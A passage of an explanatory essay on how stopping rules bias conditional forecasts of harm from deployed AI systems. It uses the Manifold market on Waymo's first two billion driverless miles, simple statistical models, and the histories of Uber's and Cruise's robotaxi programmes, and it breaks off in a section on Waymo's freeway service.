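# Selection effects in forecasts of AI harm that are conditional on continued deployment

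## What a forecast conditional on deployment asks

Forecasts of AI harm often estimate how much harm a system will have done by the time it reaches a given scale. One example is *Waymo reaches 2 billion miles with three or fewer at-fault fatalities?*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Users are betting on how many deaths the driverless cars of the robotaxi company Waymo will have caused by their two-billionth mile. Waymo had reported 271.3 million miles through June 2026, less than a seventh of that distance.

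An unsafe S may never reach X. If its cars kill several people in the first few million miles, a regulator may suspend the permit or the owner may close the service, and nobody will learn what S would have done at scale X. People who forecast harm at X are therefore forecasting for the systems that reach it, which are probably safer than the systems initially deployed. They can be right about those systems and still greatly underestimate the harm to expect if deployment continued regardless of early harm.

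A conditional forecast counts only if a stated condition comes true. Here the condition is a milestone, the scale or date that a system must reach. If the system falls short, the forecast is void, meaning that the platform cancels it without a score or payout. Platforms mark void forecasts N/A. The Waymo question, for example, resolves as N/A if the company has not announced two billion miles by 1 January 2040. A stopping rule is a formal or informal rule for ending or restricting a deployment in response to harm or alarm. Examples include a law that lets a regulator revoke a permit after a fatal crash and a board's habit of dropping products that get bad press.

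Many conditional forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. A conditional market refunds traders if its condition isn't met. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, describes a bettor who stakes $9 against someone else's $1 that carbon emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law. If the odds settle at nine to one, they imply a 90% chance that emissions rise, given that the treaty becomes law. This doesn't show that the treaty raises emissions, because rising emissions might instead frighten voters into demanding a treaty.

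A confounder is a factor that affects both whether the condition comes true and what the outcome is. In a later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight gives a medical example. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself reduces the risk a little at best. For a deployed AI system, the main confounder is the system's safety, which affects both its chance of reaching the milestone and the harm it does on the way. The result is a selection effect, a difference between the cases that meet a condition and all the cases that might have. Judging the whole group by the members that lasted is called survivorship bias, an error with a long history in the study of investment funds and medicines.

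### Two readings and a hundred imagined systems

"How much harm, given deployment?" can mean two things. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024), the blogger philh contrasts "in worlds where thing happens" with "if I make thing happen". The first is the conditional reading, usually written P(harm | deployment). The second is the interventional reading, usually written P(harm | do(deployment)), where "do" means that someone brings the condition about by choice, whatever the circumstances. An interventional forecast estimates this second probability.

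Suppose companies launch 50 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, and nobody can tell them apart at launch. A safe system causes 2 deaths by the time it reaches the milestone, and an unsafe one causes 20. Regulators and owners stop 40 of the unsafe systems early.

| | Launched | Stopped early | Reach the milestone | Deaths per system at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
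| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 5 among the 60 that get there; 11 if all 100 got there |

The 60 systems that reach the milestone cause 300 deaths, an average of 5 each, so 5 is the correct conditional forecast for a system picked at random at launch. If someone forced all 100 systems to reach the milestone, they would cause 1,100 deaths, an average of 11 each. The chance that a system is unsafe differs even more, from one in six among systems that reach the milestone to one in two among all systems launched.

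The general formula is short. Let u be the unsafe share at launch, s the share of unsafe systems that someone stops, a the deaths from a safe system and b the deaths from an unsafe one. Then:

- conditional forecast = [(1 − u)a + u(1 − s)b] / (1 − us)
- interventional forecast = (1 − u)a + ub

Only the conditional forecast depends on s. If no systems are stopped, both forecasts are 11. If regulators stop a fifth of the unsafe systems, the conditional forecast falls to 10, and if they stop all of them, it falls to 2. The launched systems are equally dangerous in all these cases, so a low conditional forecast may be due to strict regulators as much as to safe technology.

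Even when deployment causes harm, the probability of harm conditional on deployment can differ from the probability that a decision to deploy would produce. philh shows this with an imaginary DRESS-WELL Act, which would raise the chance of a boom in sales of Crocs shoes from 5% by either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs only if the answer is 5. A market conditional on the act should then stand at 10%, though signing it without the study would give 9%. The market is higher because the signing is also evidence that the act has the larger effect.

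A milestone acts as a filter, much like the assistant in another of dynomight's examples. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested letting people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. Suppose an assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Bets on the rest are void, so even a very bad appeal should be priced at 80% or more. One reader objected that this floor fails if some traders know more than the assistant. Of five forwarded appeals, they might price four at 99% and the last at 50%, and whoever bought the last one would lose. The objection is sound for the prices of individual appeals, but the forwarded appeals are still better, as a group, than the full set.

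### What the effect needs

Three things have to hold before a stopping rule can pull the conditional forecast well below the interventional one.

Selection occurs only if harm becomes visible before the milestone. A medical system whose mistakes show up five years later as late-diagnosed cancers could reach any number of patients before then. If the harm in the table were delayed like this, nobody would have grounds to stop any of the systems, all 100 would reach the milestone, and the conditional forecast would be 11.

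Someone also has to be able and willing to stop the system. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. There is good evidence that organisations give up on AI systems, both before and after release. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, then collected cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They sort the reasons for abandonment into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from stakeholders, difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. They also discuss earlier work by Johnson and colleagues on 40 public cases, mainly of systems that organisations dropped after deployment because of actual or feared harm.

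A forecaster needs to know why systems are shut down as well as how often, because many of the reasons have little to do with harm. A company that runs out of money or customers is about as likely to close a safe system as an unsafe one, so these closures void many forecasts without changing the average harm from the systems that remain. Some closures could even raise that average. If fear of liability makes careful developers quit while careless ones continue, the systems that reach the milestone will be more harmful on average than those originally deployed.

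Finally, early harm has to predict later harm. A fatal crash in the first million miles may reveal a bad system, or it may be bad luck. Suppose it is all luck, and regulators stop 20 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. Half of the remaining 60 are unsafe, as at launch, and the forecast returns to about 11. In practice it would be slightly lower, because the total at the milestone includes the early period, when the stopped systems caused more harm than the others. Repairs also weaken the link, because an owner who finds and fixes the fault behind an early death may then have a safer system than a rival that has avoided deaths by luck.

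Confounders other than safety can raise the conditional forecast. In 2022, dynomight looked at a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The implied chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Some of the difference may have come from the danger of the zone itself, and some from what a declaration would reveal about how aggressive NATO's leaders were. Likewise, a fleet might reach a deployment milestone of two billion miles because it is safe, or because a government has told its regulators to overlook problems. A forecaster who thinks the second explanation is likely should forecast more harm.

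A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert forecasts, writes in *Forecasting* that participants in its projects treat a condition such as "this policy is in force by this year" as evidence about what sort of world they would be in. This is the correct way to make a conditional forecast, but the resulting number combines the effect of the policy with everything else its adoption would imply about the world, and a reader cannot separate the two afterwards.

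### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who acts on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known case from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of this prediction would have removed the intensive care that kept their risk low. The project's researchers set aside their most accurate models, which were neural networks, because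 nobody could inspect them for similar patterns.

Intensive care plays the same role in that story as the stopping rule does in the table. The conditional forecast is 5 deaths because the systems are closely supervised, and without that supervision a regulator should expect 11. A regulator who overlooks this might decide from the forecast of 5 that the systems are safe enough to run without close supervision.

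Checking the forecast against later results might not reveal the mistake either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations radiotherapy for dying cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and it reserves treatment for the rest. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, the gap between the groups widens, and the model separates short survivors from long ones at least as well as before. The paper also proves, for simple cases like this one, that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed patients' outcomes.

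The conditional number is the right one for many people. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker deciding whether to do a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worth doing only if it causes rain. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough. A good forecast is also enough for a city planning its emergency services for a time when robotaxis have driven two billion miles, and for an insurer pricing cover for fleets that have already passed that milestone, so both should use the conditional number, 5.

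A regulator who is deciding whether to permit a launch, and who can stop the system later, needs the average number of deaths across all launches, including those later stopped. If each of the 40 stopped systems kills 3 people before it is stopped, the 100 launches cause 420 deaths, or 4.2 each. This is lower than the conditional forecast because stopped systems have less time to do harm. The interventional figure of 11 is for someone who would force deployment to continue, or who is considering giving up the power to stop it.

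### How platforms score conditional questions

According to Manifold's *FAQ*, resolving a market as N/A cancels it, returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit traders made by selling early. The site lists conditional markets among the valid uses of N/A.

On Metaculus, a forecasting platform where users submit probabilities instead of trading, a conditional pair links a parent question to a child question. Users forecast the child question twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition occurs and annuls the other. In its example, the parent question is whether it rains on one day and the child question is whether it rains on the next. If it rains on the first day, Metaculus annuls the "if No" forecast and scores the "if Yes" forecast after the second day.

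When Metaculus (2023) launched the format, one of its examples was about Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Users forecast a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus acknowledged that one factor might drive both the parent and the child question, but it also presented the pairs as a step towards measuring the impact of events and policy decisions. The 12-point gap measures impact only if there is no such factor. Metaculus later extended the format to child questions with numerical answers, so users can forecast the amount of harm as well as whether it occurs.

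In a Metaculus conditional question about system S, the parent question would be whether S reaches scale X by a given date, and the child question would be how many deaths occur by then. If regulators stop S before it reaches that scale, Metaculus annuls the "if Yes" branch, and a forecaster who expected a disaster at scale X earns nothing, even if they were right. Over many such questions, someone who kept forecasting 11 deaths would score worse than someone who kept forecasting 5, because only systems that reached scale X would count. The scoring therefore rewards the conditional reading, whatever the question's writer wanted to know. Using such forecasts to decide whether to deploy a system, as in a decision market, adds further complications.

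Conditional questions solve one problem with plain forecasts, which is that an alarming forecast can provoke the response that proves it wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. If distancing always works, and cases always surge without it, no single forecast can be right, but separate forecasts for "with distancing" and "without distancing" can both be right. Conditioning solves the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and if no confounder links the condition to the outcome. Deployment does not meet the second requirement. A frightening forecast may lead regulators to stop more of the unsafe systems, which changes the mix of systems that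 reach the deployment milestone and therefore the correct forecast.

The same paper calls a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right for conditions that have no chance. If regulators are certain to stop S before it reaches scale X, a forecast of the harm it would do at that scale can only be counterfactually correct, so it can never be scored. Asking forecasters to imagine that S reaches scale X with all else equal doesn't make the forecast scorable either. As the essay *Forecasting* points out, other things will change too, so the imagined world never occurs and nobody can check the answer.

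## The market on Waymo's first two billion miles

Manifold's Waymo question resolves Yes if the company's cars have caused three or fewer deaths when they reach two billion driverless miles. Manifold counts the death of anyone in a collision with a Waymo, including passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, but only if a government authority's final report blames the Waymo. The market is void if neither Waymo nor its parent company, Alphabet, has announced the milestone by the start of 2040.

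Manifold showed a 78% chance of Yes on 31 October 2025 and 74% on 25 March 2026. By then only 14 people had traded, exchanging about 5,400 units of play money, and a single purchase of 750 units made up about a seventh of that. A related Manifold market, *Waymo achieves aviation-grade safety at 2 billion miles with 0 at-fault fatalities?*, has the same milestone and deadline but resolves Yes only if there are no at-fault deaths. It stood at 53% on 30 October 2025, after four people had traded 246 units.

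With so few traders and no real money, neither price is strong evidence about Waymo's safety. Together, though, they suggest traders are unsure how dangerous the cars are. If traders knew the death rate, and it implied a 53% chance of no deaths by two billion miles, they would expect about 0.6 deaths and put the chance of three or fewer above 99%. The 78% price for three or fewer makes sense only if traders think the rate might be much higher. This uncertainty matters for selection because a milestone can favour safe fleets over dangerous ones only if both are possible.

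The market's description compares Waymo with human drivers, who cause about 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States, or about 27 over two billion miles. Three deaths would be a ninth of that. The comparison favors Waymo because the human figure includes every road death, while the market counts only deaths officially reported as the Waymo's fault. A matching human figure would leave out deaths for which no driver was to blame or no authority settled who was at fault, so it would be lower than 27. The comparison also favors Waymo because many of its miles are driven empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of the company's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. An empty car can kill a pedestrian but has no occupants who could die, whereas a car with a human driver always has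 at least one.

### When Waymo would get there

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage every quarter. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September 2025. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles through December 2025, 220.6 million through March 2026 and 271.3 million through June. The company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it would reach two billion in early 2035.

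Waymo has since been adding miles faster. Its total had passed 300 million by late October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). The forecasting company FutureSearch puts weekly driverless mileage at about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 million by 24 November. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would reach two billion in 2032.

Both dates fall years before the 2040 deadline. Waymo would miss the deadline only if it averaged less than 32 million miles a quarter from mid-2026 onwards, more than a third below its pace in the first half of that year. A void result would therefore probably mean that someone had stopped the service or that it had shrunk.

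Safety problems are only one reason Waymo might close. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Alphabet became unwilling to cover such losses, it might close Waymo no matter how safe the cars were.

Milder restrictions would probably delay the milestone without preventing it. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides twice in 2026 after California regulators intervened (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The first pause lasted until the end of July. Hubbard found that the company's California rides fell by 3% in the third quarter but its mileage there rose by 18%, to 33.3 million. Since the milestone counts miles with or without passengers, a setback of this kind would hardly affect the market. A restriction can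 still affect the outcome by keeping the cars off roads where they are most dangerous, so a fleet may reach the milestone with few deaths partly because regulators limited where it could drive.

### A model of deaths and closures

A simple model illustrates how far selection could move a forecast like this one. Its inputs are invented and are not estimates of Waymo's safety.

Suppose at-fault deaths occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per billion miles, and each death has probability *h* of ending the programme at once. A forecaster doesn't know *r* in advance, but their beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for quantities that cannot be negative. The distribution has shape *a*, rate *b* and average *a*/*b*. These beliefs are roughly those of someone who has seen *a* deaths in *b* billion miles.

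A fleet with a known rate of r deaths per billion miles would cause rM deaths on average over M billion miles if nobody stopped it. If a fraction h of deaths are of the kind that end a programme, an average of hrM of them would be of that kind. The fleet reaches the M-billion-mile milestone only if none of these occurs, which has probability e^(−hrM) if deaths occur at random. With h = 0.1 and M = 2, a fleet with one death per billion miles has an 82% chance of reaching the milestone, and a fleet with ten has a 14% chance.

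Arrival is therefore evidence about r. To update the forecaster's beliefs, multiply the original curve, which is proportional to r^(a−1)e^(−br), by the probability of arrival. The product is proportional to r^(a−1)e^(−(b+hM)r), which is another gamma curve with the same a and with b + hM in place of b. The average death rate falls from a/b to a/(b + hM). A fleet that arrives has also had only deaths that did not end the programme, a fraction 1 − h of the total. This leads to three formulas:

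- chance of arrival = [b/(b + hM)]^a
- expected deaths given arrival = (1 − h)Ma/(b + hM)
- expected deaths if driving continued regardless = Ma/b

The second is the conditional forecast and the third is the interventional one.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, so the forecaster expects 5 deaths per billion miles but is very unsure. If h = 0.1 and M = 2, half of all fleets reach the milestone. Because a = 1, the chance of three or fewer deaths is 1 − [m/(m + 1)]^4, where m is the expected number of deaths.

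| | Fleets that reach two billion miles | All fleets, if driving continued regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per billion miles | 2.5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths by two billion miles | 4.5 | 10 |
| Chance of three or fewer deaths | 55% | 32% |
| Chance of no deaths | 18% | 9% |

A trader in this imaginary world should pay 55 cents on the dollar for Yes, although the chance of Yes would be only 32% if driving continued regardless.

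The conditional forecast is lower than 10 deaths for two reasons. Fleets with low death rates are more likely to arrive, so the average rate among fleets that arrive is half the overall average, which alone would lower the forecast to 5. The conditional forecast also excludes deaths that would have ended the programme, which lowers it by a further tenth, to 4.5. If everyone knew that the rate was exactly 5 per billion miles, only this exclusion would matter, and the conditional forecast would be 9, even though only 37% of fleets would arrive. Most of the bias in the main example therefore comes from uncertainty about how dangerous the system is.

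Reaching two billion miles is fairly weak evidence of safety if the number of deaths isn't known. In the example, it raises b from 0.2 to 0.4, exactly as much as 200 million miles without a death would, because the rule lets the fleet keep operating after nine in ten deaths.

The bias depends heavily on h:

| Chance that a death ends the programme | Chance of arrival | Expected deaths given arrival | Chance of three or fewer deaths given arrival |
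|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 32% |
| 1% | 91% | 9 | 34% |
| 10% | 50% | 4.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 17% | 0.8 | 96% |
| 100% | 9% | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the first death always ends the programme, so every fleet that reaches two billion miles has had no deaths. The market can only resolve Yes or be void, and a price of 100% would be correct, even though the fleets would cause 10 deaths on average if they all continued.

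Closures unrelated to safety have no such effect. If a lack of money closed 30% of fleets at random, the chance of arrival in the main example would fall from 50% to 35%, and the conditional forecast would still be 4.5.

### The miles already driven

The example starts at mile zero and so ignores Waymo's driving record. In November 2025, Manifold users were still betting on the year of its first at-fault death. If the first 300 million miles passed without one, b in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the expected rate would fall from 5 deaths per billion miles to 2. Over the remaining 1.7 billion miles, the interventional forecast would be 3.4 deaths and the conditional forecast 2.3. The chance of three or fewer deaths would be 64% if driving continued regardless of deaths, and 77% given that Waymo reaches two billion miles. Selection would still lower the expected number of deaths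 by about a third, compared with more than half when forecasting from mile zero.

A good record reduces the bias because it removes some of the uncertainty, but 300 million miles is not very far for this purpose. The market's creator took the idea of a two-billion-mile test from Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates that a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it averages at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes. A fleet that averaged exactly 100 million would have about 20 fatal crashes in two billion miles. So even a spotless record over the distance Waymo has covered so far would be compatible with the market resolving No by a wide margin.

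When Koopman wrote, Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it would need about 20 years to cover the distance. Waymo's growth has greatly shortened that time, but it has also changed what the miles measure, because the fleet now runs newer software in more places.

### Changing the assumptions

The gamma curve's convenience is a poor reason to trust it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that a distribution chosen for its mathematics often adds beliefs that nobody can justify, which matter a great deal when there are few or no deaths to learn from. They calculated how many death-free miles would give 95% confidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. The answer is 69 million miles for someone who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than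 a human, and 476 million for someone who starts out only 10% sure of that.

The size of the selection effect also depends on the forecaster's starting beliefs. If the average stays at 5 deaths per billion miles but the forecaster is more confident in it (a = 4, b = 0.8), the interventional forecast stays at 10 and the conditional forecast rises from 4.5 to 7.2. If the forecaster is less confident (a = 0.5, b = 0.1), the conditional forecast falls to 3. The curve's exact shape matters less than its width. If half of all fleets cause one death per billion miles and the other half cause nine, the conditional forecast is 4.2, close to the 4.5 from the gamma version.

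#### Software that changes

The model also holds the death rate constant. Zhao and colleagues make the same simplification for part of their analysis, but note that software updates would be expected to change the rate. Suppose instead that every fleet's death rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at two billion miles. Each fleet then does as much harm as it would have done in one billion miles at its starting rate, so the formulas apply with M = 1. The interventional forecast drops to 5 deaths and the conditional forecast to 3. The bias shrinks, both in deaths and as a proportion, because there is less harm to trigger a stopping rule.

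Less predictable changes are harder to account for. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from its accumulated miles. Suppose the changes are so large that each fleet in effect gets a new, unrelated death rate every 500 million miles. Surviving one stretch is then no evidence about the death rate in the next, and the conditional forecast rises from 4.5 to 7.2. A redesign after a fatal crash can have a similar effect.

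Death rates can also rise. Koopman notes that his 20-year estimate generously assumed no update ever introduces a new defect. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five American metropolitan areas, and it is preparing to launch in London, Munich and Singapore. If new places or kinds of road bring new dangers late in the programme, the early miles will have screened out few of the fleets that handle those dangers badly.

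#### Governments that tolerate deaths

The calculation so far applies the same stopping rule to every programme. But nobody knows how regulators, owners and the public would respond to a death caused by a robotaxi, and their tolerance affects which fleets arrive. Suppose there is an even chance that deaths never end a programme and an even chance that each death ends it with probability 20%. The average chance that a death ends a programme is still 10%, but two thirds of fleets now arrive, and three quarters of those arrive in the world where deaths never end a programme. The conditional forecast rises from 4.5 to 8.2 deaths, and the chance of three or fewer falls from 55% to 42%.

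If tolerance is unrelated to danger, as it is here, the conditional forecast can approach the interventional one but cannot exceed it. It can be higher if tolerance and danger are positively correlated, for example because a government eager for robotaxis both admits dangerous fleets and overlooks the deaths they cause. If fleets average 8 deaths per billion miles in the tolerant world and 2 in the strict one, the interventional forecast is still 10 deaths, but the conditional forecast is 10.9, which reverses the usual bias.

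#### Closures that take years

Regulators and courts rarely act on the day of a crash. Suppose a fleet drives another 500 million miles between the death that ends its programme and the closure, which would take two and a half years at 50 million miles a quarter. A death in the last 500 million miles before the milestone would then come too late to stop the fleet from reaching it. In the main example, the share of fleets that reach the milestone rises from 50% to 57%, and the conditional forecast rises from 4.5 deaths to 5.3.

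As the fleet expands, it covers more miles during an investigation of a given length, so delay weakens the filter more. The market's rules add a further delay because they count a death only after a final official report. If a death occurs shortly before two billion miles, that report may not be finished when Waymo announces the milestone, and the market could resolve Yes while investigations into a fourth death are still open.

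### Other ways to word the question

A question writer who wants to know something else can replace the void clause. For example, they could ask how many deaths will occur up to the milestone or the closure of the programme, whichever comes first, so that forecasts are always scored.

In the main example, the expected number of deaths is 5. Each death ends the programme with probability h, so h times the expected number of deaths must equal the chance that the programme ends early. Here h is 0.1 and that chance is 50%, so the expected number is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Fleets that reach two billion miles average 4.5 deaths, while fleets that are closed early average 5.5, despite having driven less far.

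This count suits a regulator who will keep the power to stop the cars, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, because a quick closure lowers it. With h = 1, the expected number of deaths would be 0.9, while the same fleets would cause 10 if they kept driving. A threshold of three deaths makes this worse, since a fleet closed after its first death counts as a success. The writer would also have to define closure carefully, because a company might suspend its service for a year or keep a few cars running in one suburb.

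Dividing deaths by miles still understates the average fleet's death rate. In the example, the average fleet drives about 1.4 billion miles before it reaches two billion or closes, so the pooled rate would be 3.6 deaths per billion miles. The average fleet's true rate is 5. The most dangerous fleets contribute the fewest miles, so the pooled rate gives them too little weight.

#### A shorter distance

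Forecasters could also predict deaths over just the next 50 million miles, which Waymo would cover in about eight weeks at its November 2026 pace. Few programmes would close that quickly. In the example, 98% of fleets starting from mile zero would complete the distance. Expected deaths would be 0.22 given completion and 0.25 if driving continued regardless. The difference is 12%, compared with 55% for the full two billion miles.

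The forecast would also resolve quickly, and forecasters could make a new one every few months. But most windows would contain no deaths, so it would take many windows to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Adding up successive windows also reintroduces the selection effect, because each later forecast applies only to fleets that have lasted until then. Two billion miles contains 40 windows of 50 million miles, and in the example the 40 forecasts add up to about 7 deaths, well short of 10. Short windows would also miss a danger that appears only when the fleet is much larger, such as a software fault that affects tens of thousands of cars on the same day.

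One existing market is similar, but it has a deadline instead of a set distance. On 25 November 2025, Manifold showed a 24% chance that Waymo would be at fault in a death by the end of 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, the company would drive about 217 million miles in that time, so the price corresponds to roughly 1.3 deaths per billion miles, or 2.5 deaths in the first two billion. A fleet known to have that death rate would have a 75% chance of causing three or fewer deaths over two billion miles.

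This almost matches the main market's 74%, which might suggest that its traders made little allowance for selection. The match could easily be a coincidence, given how few people trade in these markets. The short-term price may also be too low to reflect the risk of deaths, because an official finding of fault can take longer than a year.

#### A second forecast, of arrival

The simplest remedy is to keep the conditional question and add a second one on whether Waymo will reach two billion miles by 2040, because the conditional price is hard to interpret without the price on the second question. In the model with a = 1, counting from mile zero, different stopping rules could all produce a conditional price of 74%, the price in March 2026. Those rules have very different implications for a decision to let the cars keep driving regardless.

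| Chance that a death ends the programme | Chance of arrival | Chance of three or fewer deaths if driving continued regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 5% | 87% | 68% |
| 10% | 72% | 60% |
| 20% | 38% | 37% |

A forecast of whether Waymo will reach two billion miles would help distinguish between these rows. If that forecast were near 90%, selection could not have changed the conditional price very much, but at around 40% the conditional price alone would be a poor guide to the danger of continued deployment.

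The two prices are useful even to someone who rejects the gamma model. Suppose they are 74% for three or fewer deaths given arrival and 72% for arrival. Multiplying them gives a 53% chance that Waymo both arrives and has three or fewer deaths. In those cases the fleet would do equally well if driving continued regardless, so the interventional chance of three or fewer deaths is at least 53%. The 28% of cases in which Waymo never arrives could add up to 28 points, for a maximum of 81%. If fleets that fail to arrive are no safer than those that do, the maximum falls to 74%. Under the same assumption, a 95% chance of arrival would narrow the range to 70% to 74%.

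The chance that Waymo reaches two billion miles is an imperfect guide to the stopping rule, because Waymo might also fall short for lack of money. A third question could separate the two causes by asking forecasters how likely a regulator or the company is to end the service because of deaths or injuries. If nearly all the risk of closure is financial and unrelated to safety, the 74% would need little adjustment even if Waymo were unlikely to reach two billion miles.

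## Robotaxi services that were stopped or restricted

Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all stopped or restricted robotaxi operations in the United States. Their histories help show how much safety affects which services reach a large scale. Faulty driving contributed each time, but regulators did not respond in proportion to the harm. Uber and Cruise quit permanently only when money became a problem, long after their most notorious crashes.

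### Uber after the death in Tempe

The ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh in 2016 and later in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. By the end of 2017, the cars had driven more than two million miles.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving, and the employee supervising the car was looking at her phone.

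Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. On 26 March Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state, and the company closed its Arizona operation in May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, but only by day, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two employees in each car. The programme never regained its earlier scale. In December 2020 Uber handed it to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

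Evidence from before the crash suggests that Uber was not just unlucky, although at the average American death rate, human drivers would have about a 3% chance of causing at least one death in two million miles. Days after the crash, the *New York Times* reported from company documents that Uber had been struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap.

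Tempe therefore looks like a case of selection by safety. The company stopped its cars before any official acted, so knowing a regulator's formal powers would have been little help in predicting how quickly the cars would stop.

### Cruise's lost permits

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, had driven more than five million miles with nobody behind the wheel, many of them in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

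The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, objecting to both the cars and the company's conduct. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and then recalled 950 of them. Its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over crash reports that left out the dragging.

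Cruise lost its permits because of how its car behaved after the collision and what its staff failed to disclose. Its injury record alone would not have stood out. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, or about two in five million miles, so even two or three such crashes would have been unremarkable for a fleet with Cruise's mileage.

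Stopping companies that hide faults from regulators may still leave safer services running, because those companies may also be bad at facing faults internally. But regulators can respond only to the harm they know about, so a fleet can reach a milestone either because it is safe or because its company hid its faults successfully.

Cruise resumed testing in 2024 with safety drivers in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston. On 10 December that year, General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had set back Cruise's growth by a year, which surely made the investment look worse, so the safety and financial reasons for GM's decision are hard to separate.

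Other companies left the industry without a well-known crash. Argo AI closed in 2022 because its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver in the state, down from a peak of 58. The analysis identifies Cruise as the one that has lost both its driverless permits. Some of the others may have left because their cars were unsafe, and some because they ran out of money.

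### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it had extended them to five of its 15 metropolitan areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

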